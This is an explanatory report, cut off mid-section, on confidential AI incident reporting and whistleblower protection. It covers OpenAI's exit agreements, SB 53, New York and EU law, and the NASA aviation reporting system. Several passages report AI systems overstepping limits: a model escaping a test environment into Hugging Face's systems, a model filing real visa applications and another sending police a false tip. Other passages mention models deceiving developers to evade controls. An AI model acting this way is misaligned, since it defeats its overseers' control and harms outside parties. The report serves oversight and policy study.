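# Designing Confidential AI Incident Reporting That Protects the Reporter

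## Who reports AI incidents and how reporting can harm them

AI incident reporting means telling someone who can act on it that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. The recipient may be a manager, a regulator, an independent safety body or the public. Nuclear power, aviation and healthcare all run such reporting systems, but Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that no AI scheme had reached wide use by mid-2025. Existing volunteer databases collect public submissions, which often lack the detail engineers would need to learn from a failure.

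The companies that build AI hold most of that detail. Their staff see a failed safety test or a rushed launch before outsiders do, and they have the most to lose by describing it. An employee can lose a job or shares worth a large sum. A company that admits a failure risks fines and lawsuits. A confidential reporting channel is meant to get the information out while limiting harm to the reporter, meaning the person or company that submits the report.

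### Incidents, near misses and kinds of report

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or the way people handled it, caused harm or crossed a safety limit. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes one in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an engineer had noticed the model probing the flaw and closed it in time, the event would have been a near miss, which is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents and note that the field has no agreed definition. The difference matters to a reporter because a near miss can teach the same lesson but usually leaves no victim who could sue.

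Reports can be anonymous or confidential. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who sent it. For example, an engineer might fill in an unsigned web form to say that a team skipped a required safety test. With a confidential report, the recipient knows the reporter's name and promises not to reveal it. The same engineer might telephone a safety office and answer questions for an hour, after which the office passes on only the facts. A custodian (the body that receives and holds reports) can break this promise, or a court can override it, but a custodian cannot reveal a name it never had. However, anonymity makes it harder to ask the reporter follow-up questions.

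A legally privileged report is one that a court generally cannot force anyone to hand over, such as what the engineer tells a personal lawyer about the skipped test when seeking advice. Privilege belongs to the client, which may be the company if the engineer tells the company's lawyers instead. The company may then be able to keep that conversation out of the engineer's own later lawsuit. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, raises this worry about OpenAI's internal channel.

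### The insider and the company

An insider is an employee, contractor, adviser or outside evaluator with non-public knowledge of an AI developer's work. Insiders tend to know one part of a story very well. A tester knows what the model did, and perhaps who decided to launch it anyway, but may not know whether another team had already fixed the problem. Insiders fear being dismissed, gaining a reputation that blocks their next job, losing equity, facing a claim for breach of contract and being named. They may take these risks and still not be believed. Outside evaluators face a similar problem because they work under the developer's terms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) pairs whistleblower protection with safe harbours for evaluators, which are rules against using a report made under stated conditions to punish the person who made it.

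A company reporting its own failure can often reconstruct the whole event, because it holds the logs, the users' complaints and the record of who approved what. But it fears regulators, courts, customers and rivals. Wei and Heim explain that this makes voluntary reporting fragile, because if a company must report to the same agency that can fine it, the prospect of a fine keeps it from reporting. They find that few systems succeed at both learning from failures and punishing them, because the two aims require conflicting design choices.

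The two kinds of reporter, companies and insiders, can also have conflicting interests. An insider often reports because the company has not, and the company may regard that report as a leak. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. The concern has some basis, since a useful account of a model's failure may well describe how the model works. But a reporting channel that suits companies may not suit the people who work for them.

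### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

The best-documented case of an AI company using money to discourage criticism involves OpenAI. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been giving departing employees an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox as saying that the promise lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed broke it. Employees who refused to sign were threatened with losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), which carries the opening of Vox's follow-up story, adds that employees had little time to decide and that the sums could reach millions of dollars.

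Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned and refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) puts the equity at stake at about $2 million. In an online discussion started by the forum user simeon_c, Kokotajlo said the equity made up at least about 85% of the family's net worth, and confirmed that this meant giving up $85 for every $15 the family kept. Kokotajlo refused in order to stay free to criticise the company later, without yet knowing what there would be to say. A confidentiality agreement signed on joining still restricted what Kokotajlo could disclose.

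OpenAI backed down within a week of the first story. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes a message telling former employees that the company had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI apologised and released most of them from the clause, except where the promise was mutual. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's equity and that the provision had surprised him. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported on leaked documents signed by Altman and other senior executives. So OpenAI seems never to have imposed the penalty. The threat was enough to deter people, and only someone willing to lose the money found out that the company would not carry it out.

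The following month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that ordinary whistleblower law offered them little because it protects people who report illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

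- no agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no use of vested equity to punish it;
- a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- a culture in which staff may voice such concerns openly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who go public with confidential information about risk after other routes have failed.

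The last demand came with a concession. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, the signatories accepted that people should try it first.

Six of the letter's thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all those who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The letter also showed how agreements that restrict what people can disclose can weaken the testimony they do give. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers hoping for dramatic allegations that they would be disappointed. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage concerned Microsoft, which denied it at the time. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more, but readers cannot tell whether that was the reason or the signatories had nothing more to say.

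In July 2024 anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to investigate the company's agreements. On 1 August US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms. That October, according to AIWI, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. In January 2026 it replaced the three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. Anthropic published a policy covering breaches of its own safety framework. At that point xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published a policy.

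The new OpenAI policy partly meets the letter's demands. It allows employees to report to outside authorities without notifying the company, and it offers an anonymous hotline, which OpenAI (2026) dates to April 2024, shortly before the Vox story. OpenAI (2026) says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous caller, but employees have to take that on trust. The hotline also leads to the company's own compliance team, whereas the letter had asked for an independent body as well. Reports of misconduct can lead to an investigation, but reports about AI safety get a review that OpenAI expressly declines to call a formal investigation. The policy still forbids revealing trade secrets except where the law protects the disclosure. AIWI judged that the revision addressed eight of its thirteen recommendations at least in part, but found nothing that clearly made the promise against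 retaliation enforceable beyond what statutes already require.

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. In June a former engineer sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports his claim that he was fired after repeatedly warning about safety and bias in the chatbot Grok. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) covers three more workers who say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

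Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak can tell who is right in these cases, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still inside. The ground OpenAI gave in October also matters, because its policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. A person who takes evidence of a danger outside the company may therefore commit a firing offence by reporting it, unless a statute protects that disclosure.

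### What thirty earlier cases show

A handful of disputes at AI companies cannot show how often reporters suffer. For a broader picture, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowing in other industries. Its thirty cases were drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a US advocacy group, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span fifteen industries. Beri and Baker spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 items of information.

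Many of the results are ranges because the record has gaps. The lower figure includes only cases where the sources show that something happened, and the upper figure also includes cases where the sources are unclear.

| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
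| Damage to career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

At least 26 of the 30 reporters appeared to act partly on moral grounds. Ten also seemed to bear a grudge, and eight had a financial motive, although only four had used a legal process that could have paid them a reward. At least 43% feared retaliation, and at least 47% stood to lose socially. At least 40% doubted that anyone would act on the report, which matters for design because protecting reporters does not remove that doubt. Half first reported to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it.

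Only four sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it. Beri and Baker warn against reading much into the low number, since an anonymous case is less likely to become famous and so to reach a list. The same bias affects the whole sample. Neither list includes people who noticed a fraud but said nothing because they were worried about money, or people whose reports went nowhere. The researchers noted colleagues who had kept quiet where the sources mentioned them, but found this material too sparse to release. The study therefore records the fears of people who spoke up anyway, but it cannot show what share of witnesses stay silent, which is the figure the designer of a reporting channel would most like to have.

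The study shows that retaliation was common among people whose reports succeeded, and that it could be severe. But 57–67% is not the chance that a given reporter will suffer retaliation. Lists of notable cases probably include too many with retaliation, because it makes a news story, while the people who expected the worst may never have reported. Applying the numbers to AI also requires care. The median organisation in the sample had about 38,000 employees, while the group that knows about a particular failed test at an AI company may fit in one meeting room. Beri and Baker also describe the AI industry as tight-knit, which would make a damaged reputation harder to escape.

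### The cost of going first

Suppose that four engineers each see the same model deceive its testers. Each would back up a colleague's account, but none wants to report first. The first to report has no corroboration, so a manager can attribute the complaint to a misreading or a grudge, and there is only one person to punish. The second already has corroboration and shares the risk. So all four wait, and the deception goes unreported. This extra risk of reporting first is the first-mover disadvantage. The Right to Warn signatories got around it by finding one another themselves and publishing together, but that works only for people who already trust each other enough to admit what they know.

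A channel can address the problem by changing when the custodian forwards a report. Under immediate release, the custodian forwards each report as soon as it arrives. Under matching, the custodian holds a report in escrow, where no one else can access it, until enough other reports on the same subject arrive. The number required should depend on how many witnesses there are and how likely each is to report. Under delayed release, the custodian holds the report until a set date or event, such as the reporter's departure from the company.

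Matching is appealing in sexual harassment cases because one perpetrator may have several victims who have never met, and their reports are easy to compare by the name they give. It suits AI incidents less well. For example, six people might know that a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities the week before its launch. If only one of them is willing to report, there will be no match and the report will stay in escrow permanently. If any information does come out, its source is also easy to guess in such a small group.

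The custodian also has a less clear basis for matching reports. The wrong may lie in how a system behaves, with no individual at fault, and two engineers may describe the same flaw in different words or name different model versions. But engineers can often reproduce a model's behaviour or find it in the logs, so an investigator may be able to check a single report without a second witness, which is seldom possible with a harassment complaint.

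Delaying a report can do harm in harassment cases too, since the perpetrator may harm someone else in the meantime. But when a model is already escaping a test environment, a warning may be useful for only a few hours, and a custodian that holds it until a second engineer reports the same problem will probably pass it on too late.

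## What AI reporting laws and official channels already protect

Some laws require AI companies to report incidents to the authorities, and others forbid employers to punish workers who report them. These two kinds of law overlap less than one might expect, and a hypothetical case helps show the gaps.

An infrastructure engineer at a large AI company in San Francisco learns that the testing team runs a new model overnight with live internet access and working passwords, and that nobody watches the logs. No law forbids this, and nothing has gone wrong yet. The engineer has told a manager, who says the launch date leaves no time to change the set-up. The engineer now wants to tell someone else.

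### What companies must report, and how quickly

The United States has no general federal law requiring AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) that a company that finds such behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly unless it also involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under an industry-specific rule. California, New York and the European Union have written their own rules.

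| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to police or a similar agency, if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety incident | New York State | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice |
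| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | National regulators | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure |
| US securities rules, listed companies only | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | The public, through a filing | Four business days |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Any incident involving a company's models | Government; in Anthropic's case also those affected and the public | "Immediately" |

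Most of these rules apply only after serious harm. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is reportable only if someone dies or is injured. The same is true of loss of control over a model. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized is also reportable. The only trigger that requires no injury is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU defines a "serious incident" as death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment. The EU's rules for high-risk systems may take effect later than planned, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing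 them.

Two events at Anthropic appear to fall below these thresholds. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. On the published facts, neither event looks like a critical safety incident under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and neither model seems to have been deceiving Anthropic to escape its controls.

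Anthropic disclosed both events, and the White House responded on 9 October. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had just set up, declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, point out that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. It also offered companies no confidentiality. The task force expected Anthropic to be fully open with the public and all companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software vendor Emergent and a weak source, the task force changed course in November and urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report.

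No statute backs the demand. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, but assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force also works from an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation, built around independent audits and internal controls.

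The most careful federal definitions appear in voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. Such an event counts even if nobody outside the company notices. An event does not count if an attacker hijacked the agent with planted instructions, because someone did direct the agent. A control near miss is an occurrence that stopped short of an incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

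The visa applications fit the definition of a control incident well. The unwatched overnight runs in San Francisco might count as a near miss, although a standing habit is not obviously an "occurrence". As Hoefer explains, the guidance sets up channels for sharing both kinds of event with the three agencies, but it is meant for organisations that train or test AI agents. Because the guidance is voluntary, it cannot stop a company from firing an engineer who uses such a channel without permission. Parts of the system are also unfinished. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the sharing of incident information as an area for future work.

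### The engineer's position under California law

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research group LawAI, identifies California Labor Code section 1102.5 as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, most of which are based in the state. The law covers employees in any job, at any private or public employer. They may report to a government agency, or to someone at their employer who has authority over them or the power to investigate. They need only reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of a law or regulation, whether or not such reporting is part of their job.

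The remedies are fairly strong. If an employee who sues shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the employer has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. According to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), California also treats a dismissal or demotion within 90 days of a protected report as retaliation by default.

None of this helps the engineer, because the overnight tests break no law. LawAI gives a starker example, in which a company releases a model even though its own tests show that, with a little jailbreaking, the model gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. An employee who warns the government has no protection under section 1102.5 unless the release breaks some law or regulation, which is the gap that the Right to Warn letter complained about. Judges have sometimes protected such employees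 on public policy grounds, but LawAI warns that even a lawyer often cannot predict when they will.

The same condition limits what the engineer may disclose. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. A description of how the company runs its tests could well contain trade secrets. If no law has been broken, an engineer who sends it to a regulator may be sued as well as fired. Nondisclosure agreements add to the risk. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce them against legitimate whistleblowers, but the engineer would have to disclose the information before knowing whether a court would do so.

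SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects an employee who reports lawful conduct if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. It also protects reports that the developer has broken SB 53. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. A developer may not use a contract to block such a report. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an injunction and, if they win, for legal fees.

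Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports. They must give the reporter monthly updates and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. The statute exempts employees' reports to the state and companies' incident reports from California's public-records law, so a rival cannot obtain them with a records request. This protection is weaker than attorney-client privilege. State officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, and the exemption does not by itself stop a court from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit.

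But the engineer cannot rely on these rules either. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably excludes an infrastructure engineer but includes a member of the testing team, who would still need reasonable cause to believe there is a danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways, such as help with making a chemical or biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Poor supervision of a test could lead to such harm, but that would be hard to show in advance.

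### Whether SB 53 protects too few people

Critics say the legislature conceded too much before passing the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. LawAI describes an earlier draft that would have protected employees and contractors at frontier AI companies, but the enacted definition leaves out contractors and most employees. The final text is more generous in one respect, because it requires more than 50 people to be at risk, while the draft required more than 100.

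Ganz and Koch object to both the list of routes to catastrophe and the list of people covered. They would protect reports of any danger to public safety, health or national security, whatever its cause, and would also cover contractors, former employees, job applicants, board members and outside evaluators. LawAI tested the draft of SB 53 against a hypothetical model that gives excellent instructions for building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. An employee who reported this would probably have had no protection, even if the company had lied in public about its test results, because explosives were not on the draft's list, and they are not on the enacted list either.

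SB 53's exclusion of outsiders is about to matter more, because it leaves external safety auditors unprotected and they will see much of what goes wrong. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the task force and AI company leaders agreed on 3 December to set deadlines under the September accord, including one at the end of the month for hiring these auditors.

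A narrow definition of who is covered also weakens the anonymous channel. If only the people who manage catastrophic risk have a right to use it, a company that receives an unsigned report knows roughly which few dozen employees could have written it.

The case for the narrow text is partly political. California's governor vetoed a more ambitious AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. LawAI, which wanted broader protection, thought SB 53's drafters had aimed to minimise controversy, and noted that some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of SB 53. Broader protection could also expose secrets. If a statute protected every disclosure by every employee, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one person who had access to them. The statute might also protect someone who published details of a dangerous capability that others could then copy. These risks are good reasons to limit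 what people may disclose and to whom, but much weaker reasons to exclude an infrastructure engineer who wants to write in confidence to the attorney general.

A better reply is that SB 53 widens the older statute, section 1102.5, which lets any employee report a breach of state law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its own framework therefore breaks state law, and its employees can report it. If the San Francisco company promised in its framework that someone would monitor every test of an autonomous model, the engineer has protection and probably trade-secret immunity too. If the framework is vague about monitoring, the engineer has neither. The critics are therefore right about SB 53's own whistleblower clause but somewhat too pessimistic about California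 law as a whole. However, a company that promises less in its framework also leaves its staff with less that they can safely report.

There are no public figures yet on how many people have used SB 53. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries every year from January 2027.

### New York and the European Union

New York has made the most direct appeal to AI workers. In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James urged them to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's online whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a staff report on the news site FingerLakes1.com, the appeal is open to any worker with relevant inside knowledge. James will also enforce the RAISE Act against companies that fail to publish their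 safety measures or report incidents.

The RAISE Act imposes duties on companies. An older statute, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, protects workers in New York, including employees, former employees and independent contractors in every industry. It covers reports of anything the worker reasonably believes to be "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it is illegal. In most cases the worker must first make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, which the engineer has already done. If the employer retaliates, the worker can sue for reinstatement and lost pay.

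If the engineer worked in the company's New York office, they could reasonably report the overnight tests if the danger was specific enough to satisfy a court. From San Francisco, the engineer can use the same portal but probably cannot rely on the same statute. Their only protection would then be the portal's anonymity, which would end if someone worked out who wrote the complaint.

European law gives stronger protection to the people it covers. The Whistleblower Directive, which EU countries have written into their national laws, protects anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former staff. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. A worker may report to a regulator without telling the employer first. Without the worker's consent, the regulator may share their name only with the staff handling the report,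 unless the law requires disclosure for an investigation or court case. If the worker shows that they suffered harm after reporting, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason.

The directive also sets deadlines for responding to reports, which often go unanswered. Ganz and Koch note that the recipient has seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to provide feedback. They think people hold back from reporting mainly because they expect nothing to happen.

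The AI Office, which supervises the most powerful general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports and lets staff ask the sender questions without learning their identity. Koch, who helped the office with it, describes it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. The directive's protection did not extend to people reporting breaches of the AI Act until a little over eight months after the tool opened.

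An engineer in the company's Paris office would have a decent case. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so running an agent unwatched might be a breach in Europe even though it is lawful in California. It is less clear how far the Act applies to a model that is not yet on the market. But the directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to think that their information was true and that the law covered it, so the engineer would not lose protection over an honest mistake on that point. The directive also protects people who go public when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act, which is close to the last demand of the Right to Warn letter. Ganz and Koch decline to recommend this protection for the United States, where they say it has no precedent.

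### Bills before Congress

A federal statute could give an engineer in San Francisco roughly the protection that one in New York already has. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that Senator Grassley introduced with Democratic and Republican cosponsors, would protect workers who report breaches of federal law or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that workers could report concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with double the lost pay. The bill would also cover former employees. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the senator's office presents it as a response to the restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements that AI companies have used.

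The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has made little progress. The Senate sent the bill to its labour committee the day it was introduced in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to its chairman in support, but in June 2026 Legisletter still listed the referral to the labour committee as the latest action. Members of Congress have also proposed making companies report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Merken and Scarcella quote the sponsor of one such proposal calling it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Lawmakers have debated stronger controls since July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but by mid-September they had not passed a reporting requirement.

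Even a worker whom the law fully protects could lose valuable equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Existing whistleblower statutes do not explicitly mention equity. Case law makes it likely that a court would compensate a worker for losing it, but that may not reassure someone with half a year's pay at stake. Ganz and Koch want legislators to explicitly include lost equity in the remedy.

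Many AI workers in the United States also depend on their employer for a visa. If they are fired, they may have to leave the country, which makes it much harder to bring the lawsuit that is supposed to remedy the firing. Ganz and Koch propose letting such workers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that what they reported took place.

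## Choosing who receives and holds the reports

The engineer in San Francisco who knows about the unwatched overnight tests has to choose whom to tell. The law determines which recipients the engineer can safely approach, but not which of them would handle the report well. A good custodian is independent of the company, understands the technology, can act on what it learns, and can keep the reporter's name out of court. It is also not funded by people the reports might embarrass. None of the obvious candidates meets all these conditions.

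| Custodian | Independence from the company | Power to act | Technical competence | Exposure to court orders | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | None | Can fix the fault the same day | Highest | High, unless the company claims privilege | The company |
| Hired hotline firm | Slight, since the company is its client | None | Usually low | High | The company |
| Regulator | High | Can investigate and penalise | Varies | High, and other agencies may see the report | Taxpayers |
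| Non-regulatory public body | High | Can only warn others | High if it hires from the field | High until it destroys the name | Taxpayers |
| Independent charity | Depends on its donors | Can only advise or warn | Depends on its advisers | High | Donors or member companies |
| The reporter's own lawyer | High | Can negotiate or sue | Usually low | Lowest, because of privilege | The reporter or a charity |

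### What each custodian can and cannot do

The company can act fastest, because a manager could assign someone to watch the logs the same night, which no outsider can do. But the people who receive the report may work for the people it criticises. In its 2026 policy, OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and send an update within 30. AIWI could not tell from the policy how independent the compliance team is of the lawyers and executives, and found no way to appeal. Only the appendix for EU staff requires the company to get the reporter's consent before sharing their identity.

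AIWI also cites research by Kohn and others, who found that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure alone can't show whether reporting internally is more dangerous than going outside, because if nearly everyone tells a manager first, nearly all retaliation cases will involve people who did. The legal risk of reporting only internally is clearer. In *Digital Realty*, the US Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, do not protect people who report inside their company but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

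A hired hotline firm can take a call and withhold the caller's name from its client, which protects the caller better than emailing a manager would. However, the firm cannot make the client act on the report, and its operators are unlikely to know which follow-up questions to ask about a test environment.

A regulator can compel a company to respond. Wei and Heim cite evidence that public reporting to regulators has improved product safety, especially where the regulator can take enforcement action. They also point out that a regulator may prefer not to collect reports that make its own oversight look poor. A public body without enforcement powers has less reason to avoid such reports, and reporters fear it less, but it has to persuade someone else to fix the problem.

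A charity can be independent of both industry and government if its funders are. But it has no general right to refuse a court order, and donors with strong views on AI could make its warnings look partisan. The reporter's own lawyer is best placed to resist a court order, and can often approach an authority without naming the client. Callisto, a US non-profit for survivors of sexual assault, uses lawyers as go-betweens partly for this reason. However, few employment lawyers could judge whether an AI model's behaviour was dangerous, and a lawyer acting for one client does not collect reports to look for patterns.

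### Why the FAA handed its reports to NASA

US aviation provides an unusually good test of whether a regulator or a non-regulator should receive reports. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport in cloud, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a NASA paper from about 2002, recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines. *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), adds that United had reported the incident and that the Federal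 Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, said it did not know what to do with the information.

The FAA responded by setting up its own programme in spring 1975. According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days, except in cases of accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the report went to FAA headquarters on a form with a space for the sender's name and signature, and a box to request anonymity "to the extent permitted by law".

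Eisenbraun (1980), in the law journal article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, found that the FAA ran the programme for about a year without result and that most aviation organisations opposed it. These organisations remembered an earlier FAA study of near collisions, for which pilots had supplied information because they thought the project was cooperative. The organisations believed that the FAA had then manipulated or left out the data.

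So the FAA asked NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, to take over. NASA had researchers who studied human error in flying, and it could not punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. In its first quarter, it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

The waiver of punishment was broadly the same before and after the handover, so the change of custodian is the most likely reason for the response, but it was not the only change. According to Eisenbraun, the FAA asked the main pilots' and controllers' organisations for support, and they agreed to recommend the system after it dropped airlines' names and aircraft models from the database. NASA also gave them seats on an advisory committee. An AI reporting body that copied NASA's independence but skipped these negotiations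 might get the same result as the FAA did in 1975.

### What happens to a report

Suppose an airline pilot misreads a clearance and flies 1,000 feet too low, without causing harm. The pilot fills in a form on NASA's website, describing the mistake and what led to it. An identification strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how much attention it needs. The analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. If several people have reported the same event, the staff combine their accounts into one record.

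An analyst may then telephone the pilot, because people who describe their own mistakes often leave out the detail that explains them. Eisenbraun notes that in 1979 about 16% of reports needed a follow-up call, and analysts reached roughly 70% of those reporters.

After the analysis, NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it to the pilot as proof of the report, keeping no copy. Staff delete anything else that could identify the pilot or anyone named in the account. A published report might place the event at the fictional "Airport ZZZ". NASA then destroys the original, so even NASA can no longer identify who wrote it. Until then, a court could demand the name, so the length of that period matters. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), NASA was expected to remove identifying details within 24 to 48 hours if it had no more questions. The current version, FAA's *Aviation Safety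 Reporting Program* (2021), does not specify a number of hours or days.

Two kinds of report get no such protection, and NASA passes them on with the pilot's name attached. Reports that describe a crime go to the Justice Department and the FAA. Reports that describe an accident go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes.

### What the reporter gets in return

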